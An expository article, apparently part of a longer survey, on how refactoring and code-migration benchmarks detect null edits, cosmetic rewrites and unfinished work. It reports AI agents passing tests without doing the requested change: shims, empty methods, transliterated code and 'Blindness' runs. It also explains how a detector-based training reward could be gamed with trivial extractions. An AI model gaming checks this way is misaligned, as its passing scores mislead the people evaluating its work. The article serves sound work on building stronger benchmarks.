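In *Out of style*, Munson, Ting and colleagues (2024) combined a strict comparison of edits with tests. In their Code Style Benchmark, models must restyle Python and Java programs, for example by turning loops into list comprehensions, correcting the capitalisation of variable names or moving duplicated code into a method. For most tasks, they automatically undid the style of well-styled programs and used the originals as references. They could also run tests because the programs come from CodeNet, a large collection of short programs with known inputs and outputs.

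Models often passed the tests without transforming the code, and DiffCorrect is designed to detect this. It computes the diffs from the input to the reference and from the input to the submission, then compares their sets of deleted and added lines. Each of its four checks passes if the set difference in the second column is empty.

| Check | Set that must be empty | What it requires | Null edit |
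|---|---|---|---|
| Removed correctly | reference deletions − submission deletions | The submission deletes every line that the reference deletes | Fails |
| No unexpected removals | submission deletions − reference deletions | The submission deletes nothing else | Passes |
| Added correctly | reference additions − submission additions | The submission adds every line that the reference adds | Fails |
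| No unexpected additions | submission additions − reference additions | The submission adds nothing else | Passes |

The null-edit column applies to references that both delete and add lines. For a task such as adding documentation, the first check has nothing to measure, so Munson and colleagues leave it blank. The first and third checks detect missing work, and the second and fourth detect churn.

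They tested Code Llama and StarCoder, two openly available models, with one worked example in each prompt. They also trained CodeT5, a much smaller model, on the tasks. Four of their results show how little CodeBLEU and tests revealed:

| Task | Model | CodeBLEU | Passed tests | Added correctly | No unexpected additions | Passed and correctly restyled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving duplicated Java code into a method | Code Llama | 0.89 | 70% | 0% | 3% | 0% |
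| Restoring Java annotations | Code Llama | 0.97 | 73% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Correcting Python variable names | Code Llama | 0.84 | 80% | 40% | 81% | 32% |
| Adding Python documentation | StarCoder | 0.67 | 85% | 97% | 95% | 83% |

In the first row, Code Llama's output closely resembled the reference and passed the tests on 70 per cent of programs, but it restyled no program correctly. The row with the highest rate of correct restyling has the lowest CodeBLEU, though the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. Researchers were testing these models in 2024, so the results don't show how current models would perform.

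The fourth check also shows that at most 3 per cent of the outputs in the first row were null edits. A null edit adds no unexpected lines, and the other 97 per cent added lines that the reference didn't. Many of these programs still passed the tests, which fits a cosmetic rewrite or some other harmless change better than copying.

On the variable-name task, by contrast, 81 per cent of outputs had no unexpected additions but only 40 per cent had all the required ones. At least 41 per cent therefore added nothing unexpected but left out at least one required addition, as a null or unfinished edit would.

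### When a correct edit differs from the reference

All these measures rest on the assumption that a good edit looks like the reference. Ren and colleagues give a counterexample in which a submission differs from the reference only in the name of a local variable. They write that a human expert would give it full marks, but its BLEU score is about 70. Its CodeBLEU score is in the mid-80s because the syntax and data-flow parts of CodeBLEU ignore names.

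The method-extraction task in the Code Style Benchmark has the same problem. In one example, a program applies the same arithmetic to `n` and then to `m`, and the reference moves it into a method called `extracted_0`. A model that extracts the same method but calls it `pairs`, arguably a better name, has done the refactoring, but its edit fails DiffCorrect because the lines that define and call the method don't match the reference. The worked example in the prompt may have shown the expected naming pattern, but a score of 0 on this task still doesn't prove that Code Llama never removed duplication.

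A bug often has more than one valid fix. In the Excision Score experiment, 45 per cent of the HumanEvalFix outputs passed the tests but only 2 per cent matched the reference exactly. Exact match therefore rejected at least 95 per cent of the passing outputs. On CanItEdit, 40 per cent passed and 5 per cent matched. Some passing outputs may contain errors that the tests missed, but such errors are unlikely to explain a gap this large.

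Ren and colleagues say the correct output in their bug-fixing data is usually unique. Exact match correlated almost perfectly with human ratings in their study, partly because the judges scored outputs against that one fix. Assuming a single correct output is more reasonable for fixing a wrong operator in a 40-token function than for reorganising a class.

EditProgress can be especially low for valid alternative fixes. If a correct fix to the 200-token function ends up 30 tokens from the reference, its similarity is 85 per cent but its EditProgress is −2, lower than the −0.5 for the wrong edit in the earlier example. Its Excision Score would stay at or above 0, but would be low if the fix and the reference used different code.

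A benchmark can reduce this error by including several references. Gruzinov and colleagues suggest one reference for each substantially different solution, such as two sorting algorithms, with a measure that tolerates small variations in how each is written. Listing every acceptable version would be impractical, because a single new function might fit in dozens of positions. Excision Score tolerates some of this variation, since it can match a function that the submission inserted in a different place from the reference.

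Newer measures based on language models haven't solved the problem. *What can Large Language Models Capture about Code Functional Equivalence?* (2024) found that measures such as CodeBERTScore, which compares learned numerical representations of code, correlated only weakly with passing tests on HumanEval, with no measure's correlation averaging above 0.31 across programming languages. HumanEval tasks involve writing new functions, so these results show that wording is a poor guide to correctness even when there is no original code to copy.

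*Next Edit Prediction* (2025), a benchmark in which a model predicts a programmer's next change, uses several levels of matching. Exact match requires the whole output to be identical to the real next version. Partial match requires the expected edit to appear among the model's edits, and position match requires an edit in the right place. A null edit fails all three, but partial match doesn't penalize unnecessary extra edits. Because the code comes from too many sources to run, the benchmark also uses a language model to judge whether the edit works.

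Both a null baseline and a measure that gives the null edit zero expose copying, but a scorer can't use either to determine whether an unfamiliar edit is valid. Rewarding distance from the input wouldn't solve this problem either. For refactoring, a scorer can check the program's structure for the requested change, such as the removal of a duplicated block, without a reference text.

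## Refactoring benchmarks: checking that the requested structure appeared

A refactoring should remove some structures from a program and introduce others, and a scorer can check for both without a reference text. *CODETASTE* (Thillen, Mündler and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 100 large refactorings built on this idea. Each task has static rules, which are patterns that can be searched for in source code without running the code. The rules specify which structures should be gone after the refactoring and which should be there instead.

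Thillen and colleagues drew the tasks from real GitHub commits that edited at least 45 files and had messages with words such as "deduplicate" or "reorganize". They rejected commits whose messages contained "fix" or "lint", and preferred diffs that compress poorly, because a repetitive search-and-replace compresses well. A small language model then scored how likely each remaining commit was to be a pure refactoring. The final set covers 87 repositories and six programming languages.

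The developers edited an average of 91.5 files and 2,605 lines per task. A few very large commits raise those averages, and the benchmark's website, LogicStar's *CodeTaste*, gives medians of 73 files and 1,515 lines.

Each commit yields two versions of the task. On the instructed track, the agent gets a detailed description of the refactoring, about 1,900 characters long. On the open track, it gets only about 38 characters naming an area to improve, such as "Update test mocking dependencies", and has to decide what to change.

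### Rules that the original code must fail

A rule describes a pattern in the syntax tree, with placeholders where names may vary. In one task, the developers replaced a general JavaScript helper, `useStoreSelector`, with separate functions for each kind of data. The removal rule searches for calls to `useStoreSelector`, and the addition rule searches for a call to any function that picks out a single field and has a name starting with "use" and ending with "Store". A submission can satisfy the addition rule whether it names its function `useSettingStore` or `useSystemStore`, but DiffCorrect, which compares whole lines, would reject one of them.

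A language-model agent writes the rules. It sees the original code and the task description but not the developers' version, so it can't simply copy their edits into patterns. A checking tool accepts a rule only if it separates the two versions:

| Rule | Matches in the original code | Matches in the developers' version |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | At least one | None |
| Addition | None | At least one |

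This applies the fail-first test to structure instead of behaviour. A null edit fails every rule because the tool has already confirmed that each one fails on the original code.

The average task has 63 removal rules and 18 addition rules. Some addition rules require a choice that another competent developer might not make, such as the exact name of a new class, so Thillen and colleagues had a second language model filter those out. A human expert then labelled 30 addition rules and agreed with the filter on 24. The expert thought 5 of the 19 rules the filter had kept were too restrictive. The sample is small, but it suggests a fair number of arbitrary rules remain.

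### From rules to a score

*CODETASTE* reports three measures besides the test result:

- Instruction-following rate = rules satisfied / all rules
- Alignment = instruction-following rate if the tests pass, and 0 if they don't
- Change precision = changed lines that the rules match / all changed lines

For precision, a deleted line counts as matched if a removal rule covered it in the original, and an added line counts as matched if an addition rule covers it in the submission. The alignment score doesn't include precision.

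Thillen and colleagues set the standard for passing by running the test suite five times on the original code and five times on the developers' version. A submission must pass at least as many tests as the lowest pass count in those ten runs and fail no more than the highest failure count. This allows for tests with unstable results, but because it compares totals, a submission could break one test and repair another without being detected.

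The instruction-following rate is stricter about removals than additions, because a removal rule fails if even one match remains in the repository, while an addition rule passes if one match appears anywhere. In a task on Bytebase, a database tool, Claude Sonnet 4.5 satisfied every rule after editing 43 files. The developers had edited 51, so Thillen and colleagues call the score inflated.

Removal rules also outnumber addition rules by more than three to one. On a task with the average mix, a submission that deleted every unwanted pattern and introduced nothing would satisfy about 78 per cent of the rules. The tests stop a model from deleting code that the program needs.

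### The five submissions under four rules

The earlier five-submission task, in which a module contains the same ten-line block twice, shows how much depends on the wording of the rules. Suppose the block contains a three-line loop, and the two copies sit inside two longer functions. The rule set has four rules:

- Removal: the loop inside the first function.
- Removal: the loop inside the second function.
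- Addition: a function whose whole body is the block.
- Addition: a function call where the block used to stand.

All four use placeholders for variable names. A stricter set uses the original variable names and requires the removal rules to match all ten lines of the block. Suppose also that E, the unfinished refactoring, moved two lines outside the loop into a small helper, leaving neither copy with all ten lines.

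| Submission | Rules satisfied, with placeholders | Rules satisfied, exact text | Change precision, with placeholders |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: unchanged | 0% | 0% | undefined |
| B: renamed and reformatted | 0% | 50% | 6% |
| C: extracted the helper | 100% | 100% | 58% |
| D: extracted the helper and rewrote other code | 100% | 100% | 26% |
| E: removed two duplicated lines | 0% | 50% | 0% |

*All numbers are illustrative.*

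With placeholders, the rules work as intended, except that E gets nothing for removing a fifth of the duplication. With exact text, B earns half marks for renaming variables, because the old pattern no longer matches. E also earns half marks. A removal rule therefore guards well against null edits, but it guards against cosmetic rewrites only to the extent that its pattern is general. The checking tool doesn't test for this, since it runs each rule only on the original and the developers' version. Running the rules on a copy of the original with every local variable renamed would be an easy extra check.

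C and D tie on the rules, and only precision separates them. C is the edit a programmer would choose, but its precision is just 58 per cent. Its diff contains 33 changed lines, with 20 deleted from the two functions and 13 added for the helper and the two calls. The addition rules cover all 13 added lines, while the removal rules cover only the six lines in the two loops. The other 14 deletions are just as necessary, but they lower C's precision because no rule covers them.

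### What the agents did

Thillen and colleagues tested five agents. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so the gaps between measures matter more here than the agents' ranking.

| Model | Rules satisfied, instructed | Tests passed, instructed | Alignment, instructed | Tests passed, open | Alignment, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 89.0% | 76% | 69.6% | 87% | 7.9% |
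| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 70.4% | 47% | 34.4% | 79% | 7.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 67.0% | 43% | 32.1% | 66% | 6.2% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 62.8% | 49% | 30.5% | 71% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3 Coder | 36.4% | 30% | 10.7% | 58% | 2.0% |

All five agents passed the tests more often on the open track than on the instructed one, but with far lower alignment. Given a vague request, they tended to make small, safe edits. Scoring only the tests would have made the agents appear better at refactoring without specific instructions.

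On the instructed track, the agents differed more on the tests than on the rules. GPT-5.2 made targeted edits, while Sonnet 4.5 often ran search-and-replace commands across the whole repository. Such commands quickly satisfy removal rules but can break the build.

The open-track figures in the table come from agents that started editing straight away. When GPT-5.2 planned before editing, its alignment rose to 15.1 per cent. When it wrote several plans and a judge that knew the developers' refactoring picked the closest one, alignment reached 20.6 per cent. Planning made the patches of GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 Codex Mini and Sonnet 4.5 two to three times larger. Some of the low open-track scores therefore come from agents changing too little code, and a little prompting can raise them.

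In one case, GPT-5.2 came close to making a null edit. The developers of aws-cli, Amazon's command-line tool, had replaced an outside testing package with Python's built-in equivalent in 178 test files. GPT-5.2 instead updated two shared files and added a shim, a small adapter that let the old import statements keep working. It left all 178 test files unchanged and satisfied 3.1 per cent of the rules. Regression tests are unlikely to catch a shim, because it is designed to keep old code working.

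The rules were too strict on the same task. Sonnet 4.5 updated the two shared files and 144 of the 178 test files, but it imported the built-in package directly, whereas the developers had imported it through a file of their own. It satisfied 15.6 per cent of the rules, a score that Thillen and colleagues concede is a bit harsh.

Alignment on the open track also measures whether the agent chose the same refactoring as the developers. When Sonnet 4.5 was asked to "Refactor routing system" in Bytebase, it reorganised routing on the server and scored 0, because the developers had standardised route names in the browser code. The score doesn't show whether the model's work was good, since the rules describe a different refactoring. The instructed track is better evidence about null edits, because there the agent is told what the scorer will look for.

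### Why the developers' own precision is 48.5 per cent

The developers' commits satisfy every rule by construction, but their change precision averages only 48.5 per cent, meaning that more than half the changed lines in an average commit match no rule.

Some of those lines are probably unrelated to the refactoring, since developers often tidy other things in the same commit. But the C example suggests that the measure would fall well short of 100 per cent even for a commit that contained only the refactoring, because a rule picks out a telltale feature of the old or new structure and a refactoring also has to change the lines around it. Moved code is especially hard to cover, because an addition rule can't match anything in the original, so it misses lines that only changed place unless it ties them to their new location.

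The agents' precision on the instructed track was almost the same as the developers': 48.4 per cent for GPT-5.2, 50.1 for Sonnet 4.5 and 50.2 for GPT-5.1 Codex Mini. Thillen and colleagues read this as a sign that agents with clear instructions stay within scope. That seems right on average, but individual tasks can differ. In Bytebase, GPT-5.2 satisfied every rule but edited 87 files where the developers had edited 51, and its alignment score does not account for the other 36.

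Multiplying alignment by precision to penalise extra changes would favour incomplete edits. The developers' complete refactoring would score about 48.5 per cent, while a submission that satisfies half the rules and touches only matched lines would score 50 per cent, because its precision is 100 per cent.

A fairer penalty would compare each submission's precision with the developers' on the same task and deduct points only if it was well below theirs. The penalty would also have to apply only to submissions that satisfy most of the rules, because otherwise a near-null edit with two well-chosen lines would have the best precision. Even then, a valid refactoring with a different design could have more unmatched lines than the developers' version. As it stands, precision is more useful reported beside the score than included in it.

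### SWE-Refactor: detecting the type of refactoring

Refactorings have standard names. Extract Method turns part of a method into a new method, Inline Method does the reverse, and Move Method puts a method in another class. A tool called RefactoringMiner compares the syntax trees of two versions of a Java program and lists the refactorings that lead from one to the other. Xu, Yang and Chen (2026), in *SWE-Refactor*, use it as a scorer. (Their benchmark is separate from the similarly named SWE Refactor Bench, which uses a model to judge whether a migration happened.)

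*SWE-Refactor* has 1,099 refactorings by developers of 18 Java projects. Of these, 922 consist of a single operation and 177 combine two, such as extracting a method and then moving it. The model gets the method, its surroundings and the type of refactoring to perform. A submission succeeds if the project compiles, its tests pass and RefactoringMiner finds the requested type. Unchanged code compiles and passes the tests, but it fails the benchmark because RefactoringMiner finds no refactoring.

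| Model | Compiled and passed tests | Requested refactoring detected | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 537 | 636 | 438 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 554 | 674 | 457 |

The difference between the first and last columns is the number of submissions that only the detector caught. It is 99 for GPT-4o-mini and 97 for DeepSeek-V3, in each case about 18 per cent of the submissions that passed the tests. The totals don't show whether these were null edits, cosmetic rewrites or refactorings of the wrong type. More submissions were caught only by the tests. For GPT-4o-mini, 198 contained the requested refactoring but failed to compile or broke something.

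Both models are old. OpenAI's newer GPT-5.1-Codex, running as an agent on a sample of 200 tasks, solved 75.5 per cent. It solved 82.6 per cent of the single refactorings but only 39.4 per cent (13 of 33) of the combined ones. Xu and colleagues attribute most of the failures to agents that carried out only part of the request or chose a different transformation. Tests alone would have missed most of these failures.

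When one copy of GPT-4o-mini wrote code and another reviewed it over several rounds, successes rose from 438 to 579. Some of the remaining failures were empty methods, which compiled and passed the project's tests. RefactoringMiner rejected them because an extracted method has to contain the extracted code.

### What a trivial extraction earns

RefactoringMiner can also supply a training reward. A simple version adds a point if the tool detects an Extract Method refactoring in the model's output and subtracts a point if it doesn't.

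Under this scoring, returning the code unchanged earns −1, the lowest score available, so a model gains nothing by doing it. A cosmetic rewrite that extracts nothing also earns −1. But a score of +1 doesn't distinguish a trivial extraction from a thorough one. Suppose a method of 60 lines mixes three jobs, and the model moves a single line, `total = total + price`, into a new method called `addPrice`. That is an Extract Method refactoring, so a detector that recognises it gives +1, the same score the model would get for separating the three jobs cleanly.

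The trivial extraction is easier to produce and much less likely to break anything, so adding a reward for passing the tests favors it further. Training would push a model towards the smallest extraction that the detector accepts. In the five-submission example, A and B would earn −1 and C, D and E would all earn +1, so the full refactoring would get the same reward as the one that removed two duplicated lines.

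Detection errors matter more in training than in a benchmark. Xu and colleagues cite an average recall of 94 per cent for RefactoringMiner, meaning that it finds 94 of every 100 refactorings present. If that figure held for Extract Method, a model that always refactored correctly would average 0.94 − 0.06 = 0.88 points, because each missed refactoring would score −1 instead of 1. The model could raise its average by producing more of the extractions that the tool detects reliably, which are not always the ones a programmer would want.

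The obvious fix is to check what the extraction achieved. The reward could require the original method to shrink by a given share, or a named duplicate to disappear. *SWE-Refactor* is partly protected because its prompt describes the expected transformation, but success still depends mainly on whether the right type of refactoring occurred. It also reports CodeBLEU against the developer's version to measure how human-like the code is, but this score does not count toward success.

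### SWE Atlas: a checklist for unfinished work

Detection rules and refactoring types both work poorly for the last stage of a refactoring, when the old code must be removed. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) includes separate requirements for this stage. Professional engineers wrote the instructions for its 70 refactoring tasks and an average of 17.4 yes-or-no criteria for each one. Scale AI's *SWE Atlas* leaderboard divides the tasks into 29 that break up large pieces of code, 20 that change an interface, 14 that extract shared code and 7 that move code elsewhere.

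A submission first has to pass the regression tests without editing any test file. In the 64 per cent of tasks that specify a new interface, hidden tests can call that interface, and a null edit fails those tests because the interface doesn't exist. A language model then reads the diff and checks it against the criteria. The submission resolves the task only if it meets every mandatory criterion.

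In one task, the agent has to move the code that deletes a customer's web domain out of a controller and into a separate function. Some of the published criteria are:

- The submission creates `delete_custom_domain` in the specified file.
- The controller calls it.
- The controller no longer has the four imports that it used only for deletion.
- The submission doesn't remove the deletion feature altogether.

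A null edit meets the last item, since it removes nothing, but the all-or-nothing rule gives it no credit for that, as in SWE-bench.

The criteria greatly affect the scores. Raghavendra and colleagues estimate that every model would pass 60 to 80 per cent of the tasks if only the tests counted. In the leaderboard's breakdown for a common agent setup, test pass rates are between 65 and 75 per cent, while the share of tasks on which a model meets the mandatory criteria ranges from below 35 to 55 per cent. Tests alone therefore inflate the scores and make the models look more alike than they are.

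Agents often build the new structure and leave the old one beside it. A task on k6, a load-testing tool, asked for a single `RunSourceData` method to replace two existing ones, and told the agent to delete `SetMain` and the two fields that only it used. Claude Opus 4.7 did so. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the new method and left `SetMain`, `RunMain` and both fields where they were. (It also failed a hidden test, because the new method ran the code again on a repeated call when it should have returned the stored result.)

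A submission like this is harder to classify than a null edit. The requested structure appeared, and a scorer that checked only for additions would give full marks. But the program now has two ways of doing the same thing, which arguably makes it worse. *CODETASTE*'s removal rules catch the same fault if one of them names the old method. The *SWE Atlas* criteria can also cover requirements that are hard to write as a pattern, such as whether the new function serves every place that needs it.

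The drawback is that the scoring relies on a model's judgement. Three experts reviewed each task, and the benchmark excludes criteria that at least two of them found invalid, ambiguous or too prescriptive. Raghavendra and colleagues also advise using the same version of the judge model when comparing scores. The criteria do little to prevent over-editing, because they penalise specific mistakes, such as circular dependencies, and a model could rewrite unrelated code without making any of them.

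The three benchmarks differ too much in their tasks for anyone to compare scores between them, but the table shows where each one stood at its latest published results:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Rule for credit | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CODETASTE* | 100, in six languages | Share of structural rules satisfied, if the tests pass | 69.6% instructed and 20.6% open (GPT-5.2) |
| *SWE-Refactor* | 1,099, in Java | Compiles, passes tests, requested type detected | 75.5% on 200 tasks (GPT-5.1-Codex) |
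| *SWE Atlas*, refactoring | 70, in six languages | Passes tests and all mandatory criteria | 54.8% (Fable-5, June 2026) |

The *SWE Atlas* figure has a margin of 6.8 points either way, and Scale AI ranks six systems joint first.

### Planting the fault first

A benchmark can avoid guessing which structure matters by inserting the fault itself. SmellBench uses code smells injected into existing code. A code smell is a feature that suggests poor design, such as an overlong method or a duplicated block. Unlike mined commits, injected smells give the scorer the exact problem, its location, and the assurance that a version without it exists.

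A null edit leaves the code smell in place, so any check that detects the smell in the starting code will also reject the null edit. Cosmetic rewrites are a greater risk. If the check is a threshold, such as a maximum of 50 lines per method, a model can pass by splitting a method at line 50 without making either half easier to understand. Injected faults may also be more uniform than those developers leave over years of work, so a good score may not carry over to old code.

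### Refactorings that pass the tests and change behaviour

Structural checks make the behavioural tests more important, because they reward a model for changing more code. The empty methods in *SWE-Refactor* passed the project's own tests, even though Xu and colleagues had kept only tasks in which at least one test ran the refactored code. A test can run a line without checking its result. *CODETASTE* accepts a project if it has at least 10 tests and 30 per cent of them pass, so a few of its tasks may have weak test suites, although the average task has more than 1,600 tests.

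Differential fuzzing is a stronger check. A program generates thousands of inputs, runs the original and the refactored code on each, and compares the results. Nobody has to write down the expected outputs, because the original code produces them. This suits refactoring better than bug repair, where some of the original code's outputs are wrong.

In the earlier example of an edit that fails on an empty array, a fuzzer that generates arrays of random length will try an empty one almost at once, and the two versions will behave differently. An input that exposes a difference is good evidence because a programmer can run it and see the result. Finding no difference is weaker evidence because the fuzzer may have missed the one input that matters. Fuzzing also works best on functions with simple inputs. Code that uses a database or a network is much harder to run thousands of times.

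A refactoring may also change an interface on purpose, and then the scorer has to translate each input for the new version. A fuzzer can replace or extend the regression tests, but a null edit passes either check, so a refactoring benchmark still needs its structural rules.

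## SWE Refactor Bench: a separate check that the migration happened

SWE Refactor Bench, which Hong and colleagues published in August 2026, has a language model read the submitted code and judge whether the migration took place. A submission that fails this check scores zero, however many tests it passes. Structural rules and refactoring detectors recognise particular patterns in code, but a migration can replace every line of a project, so often no single pattern shows that it was done.

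The 20 tasks use open-source projects, from an 803-line upload server to SQLite, a database engine of 358,006 lines. The agent must rewrite the project in another language in seven tasks, replace its framework in seven, move it to a new platform in three and replace its build tools in three. It works alone, with a time limit of 6 to 30 hours depending on the task and no network access except to its own model. Hong and colleagues also collapse each project's version history into a single commit, in case an old commit describes an earlier migration.

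### Why the original passes every recorded test

Hong and colleagues get the expected results by running the original program and recording what it does. A submission passes the check on an input if it behaves the same way as the original program did on that input.

1. A null edit submits A itself, so it matches A(x) on every recorded input.
2. A new check on another input y has A(y) as its expected result, and the null edit matches that too.
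3. Adding checks in this way can therefore never produce a suite that the null edit fails.

The argument relies on the program behaving the same way on every run and on the checks testing only behaviour. A check that no C files remain would fail the original, but it tests the source code.

When Hong and colleagues build a task, they enforce the first step by scoring the original code against itself and rejecting the task unless that code passes everything, which is the opposite of SWE-bench's filter.

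SWE Refactor Bench uses the name Blindness for runs that pass every fixed check although the migration didn't happen. The name refers to the tests, which can't detect the missing work. The abstract calls returning the original code a "hack", but the paper later notes that doing so circumvents no check and earns full marks under the rules. The later description seems fairer.

*RepoMod-Bench* (2026), which also tests migrated repositories from the outside, hides its test suites from agents to prevent shortcuts. This stops an agent from writing code to fit particular tests, but a null edit can still pass because it requires no knowledge of them.

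### The audit, the fixed checks and the verifiers

A submission goes through three stages:

- **Migration audit.** Each task has 5 to 10 criteria, 136 in all. A judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol, assesses each criterion three times, and the majority decides. The submission must meet every criterion.
- **Behavioural tests.** The tasks have 130,118 fixed checks between them, from 113 for GraphHopper, a route planner, to 21,769 for a blogging site called Conduit. The submission must pass every check for its task.
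- **Agentic verification.** Six coding agents get an hour each to find a difference in behaviour that the fixed checks missed. Each must hand in a program that passes on the original and fails on the submission.

The verifiers do a more directed version of differential fuzzing. On ChartMuseum, a server for software packages, one difference was that the original and migrated versions sent an upload request to different handlers when its header had an extra space. The task's author hadn't known about the rule behind this, so they couldn't have written a check for it.

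The published scores fit this formula:

Score = M × T × (40 + 10v)

M is 1 if the submission meets every migration criterion and 0 otherwise. T is 1 if it passes every fixed check and 0 otherwise. The variable v is the number of verifiers, out of six, that find no difference. If all six find no difference, the submission is accepted and scores 100.

M and T are both gates. GPT-5.6 Luna, at medium effort, passed 66.6 per cent of the fixed checks on average but scored 0 because none of its 20 runs passed both gates.

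The audit has to multiply the score because without M, a null edit would score 100. It passes the fixed checks, and no verifier can find a difference because the program hasn't changed.

If the audit instead added 25 points and behaviour supplied the other 75, a null edit would score 75 on every task. The best configuration, Claude Opus 5 at its second-highest effort setting, averaged 47.0 under the actual formula and would average at most about 63 under this one, so an agent that did nothing would rank first. Giving the audit more weight would lower the null edit's score, but it would also give more points to migrations that don't work.

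### Where the 520 runs stopped

Hong and colleagues tested eight models at various effort settings, 26 configurations in all, and ran each configuration once on every task.

| | Passed every fixed check | Failed at least one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed the audit | 88 | 252 | 340 |
| Failed the audit | 30 | 150 | 180 |
| Total | 118 | 402 | 520 |

Of the 88 runs that reached the verifiers, 28 passed all six, or 5.4 per cent of all runs. Thirteen of the 20 tasks were not solved by any model.

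Only the audit stopped the 30 Blindness runs, about 6 per cent of the total, since the fixed checks would have rejected the other 150. But those 30 were a quarter of the 118 runs with perfect test results. On four tasks, every run with a perfect test result failed the audit, so a benchmark using only the fixed checks would have reported all four as solved.

Seven of the eight models produced at least one Blindness run, and more effort didn't reliably prevent these runs. Claude Opus 5 had none at its lowest effort setting and two at its highest. Nine of the 30 Blindness runs came from the upload server, the smallest project.

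The tests rejected many more migrated submissions than the audit rejected unmigrated ones with perfect test results. Some of the 252 migrated submissions that failed the tests came very close to passing. On Conduit, where the task was to replace the Vue framework with React, four models each failed only one of 21,769 checks, and it was the same check. The original site's home page address ends in `/#/` and the new one's ends in `/`, which breaks bookmarks and shared links. Hong and colleagues reasonably call this a real regression. But an almost finished migration gets the same zero as a null edit, so the counts in the table are more informative than the average score.

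### Five Rust versions of cmark

The tests can miss more than null edits. Hong and colleagues illustrate two ways an agent can appear to rewrite C in Rust while keeping the old code. It can copy the C text into a file with a Rust name, or write a thin Rust shim that passes every call to the original C. A third group of submissions, in one of the language tasks, is harder to judge.

The project is cmark, a 22,619-line C library that converts Markdown text into web pages and other formats, and the task is to reimplement it in Rust. None of the 26 attempts passed both the audit and all 4,184 fixed checks. Six passed the audit but failed at least one check, and five passed every check but failed the audit.

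Those five each met seven of the eight criteria, including those requiring that no C remain in the build and that the program not link to a prebuilt copy of the original. They failed the criterion that Rust must be the implementation, because their Rust reproduced the control flow of the C statement by statement. In one attempt by Claude Opus 5, the judge found the same hand-managed pointer stack as in the C code, with the same names in the same order, and called the result "the original transliterated into unsafe Rust".

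Rust's compiler normally tracks which part of a program owns each piece of memory, which prevents errors such as using memory after freeing it. Code marked `unsafe` can work with raw pointers, as C does, without that protection. A transliteration into unsafe Rust keeps much of the C version's memory risk.

A measure of textual difference would not have detected this. C and Rust have different syntax, so nearly every line changes and a line-based change share d is close to 1. A score that rewards difference would give these submissions almost full marks. The copied C file could also score as changed, because a tool that matches files by name would report one file deleted and another added, even though the contents are identical.

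### Does the task rule out a transliteration?

Hong and colleagues describe the cmark task as producing the same two libraries and command-line program in Rust 1.90, with the same public header and binary interface and no outside packages. That description doesn't require a new memory design or limit `unsafe` code. A port that keeps the old design and relies on `unsafe` code also seems to meet the criterion that Rust must be the implementation, read literally, since no C implementation remains.

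The argument for rejecting the transliterations is that they miss the purpose of the migration. Hong and colleagues chose projects in which removing the old technology should affect the design, and a major reason to move from C to Rust is memory safety. An existing tool, c2rust, already translates C into unsafe Rust mechanically, and *Project-Level C-to-Rust Translation via Pointer Knowledge Graphs* (2025) discusses two systems that try to make its output more idiomatic. An agent that produces only what c2rust could has left out that harder part of the work.

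But an agent couldn't easily know what the judge would accept. The task fixes an interface through which callers pass raw pointers, so some `unsafe` code is unavoidable. Translating statement by statement is also a sensible first step for a team that must avoid regressions, because it is less likely to change behaviour. The results are consistent with this. Only the five transliterations preserved everything the checks measured, yet they scored zero, the same as a submission that returned the C untouched.

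The rejection therefore follows from the reason for migrating to Rust, but not from the task description. Stating the requirement there would fix this. *CodeMeepo* (2026) defines a migration as a fixed set of obligations, each paired with the kind of evidence that can show it has been met. For cmark, one obligation might be that `unsafe` appears only in the functions that outside callers use, with a count as the evidence.

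Researchers already have suitable counts. *Project-Level C-to-Rust Translation via Pointer Knowledge Graphs* measures the uses of `unsafe` and the warnings from Clippy, Rust's style checker. *Translating Large-Scale C Repositories to Idiomatic Rust* (2025) also counts raw pointers and the arithmetic done on them. Both papers use these counts to compare translation methods. Using one as a benchmark's pass mark would create a new loophole. An agent could lower the `unsafe` count but keep the old design by replacing each pointer with an index into a large array and managing the indices by hand.

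A less severe approach would separate essential criteria from desirable ones, as Scale Labs does in SWE Atlas with the labels "must-have" and "nice-to-have". If safe memory design were a nice-to-have, a working Rust library that lacked it would still count as a migration, with the weakness recorded in the result.

### How often people agree with the judge

Two software-engineering researchers from outside the project labelled 156 runs on six tasks as genuine migrations or not. They had the same criteria as the judge but did not see its verdicts.

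| | Judge: migrated | Judge: not migrated |
|---|---|---|
| Humans: migrated | 75 | 14 |
| Humans: not migrated | 2 | 65 |

The humans agreed with the judge on 140 runs, or 89.7 per cent. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement in which 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect, was 0.795. In 14 of the 16 disagreements, the judge was stricter.

Few of these errors affected the outcome. Of the 14 runs that the judge wrongly rejected by the humans' standard, 12 would have failed a fixed check anyway, so at most two lost credit because of the audit. Of the two runs it wrongly passed, one failed a fixed check. Four of the six verifiers found a fault in the other, which wasn't accepted but still earned 60 points under the formula.

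The six tasks include 15 of the 30 Blindness runs, so the humans disputed at most two of those 15 verdicts. On cmark they disagreed with the judge about only one of the 26 runs, so they also rejected at least four of the five transliterations. This agreement is good evidence that the judge applies the criteria much as people would. Because the humans used the same criteria, it is little help in judging whether those criteria are right.

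The judge was also fairly consistent, with all three of its readings agreeing on 96.3 per cent of 3,536 verdicts. But a run has to meet every criterion, so a rare split can still decide the result. Of the 340 runs that passed the audit, 35 had a two-to-one vote on at least one criterion and would have failed if a single dissent had been enough to fail a run.

GPT-5.6 Sol also competes in the benchmark it judges. It passed 57.1 per cent of submissions by GPT models and 72.5 per cent of the rest, which makes strong favouritism unlikely. A small bias could still be hidden if the GPT submissions were worse, as Hong and colleagues think they mostly were. A better test would measure the judge's errors against the human labels separately for each model family.

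### Checks that need no judge

Some migrations produce a change that a program can detect. *MigrationBench* (2025), a benchmark of repositories moving from Java 8 to later versions, runs the tests and also checks the version number stored in the compiled code, so a repository that still compiles for Java 8 fails the version check. The benchmark also compares the list of test methods before and after the migration and requires that the number of tests doesn't fall, so an agent can't pass by deleting tests.

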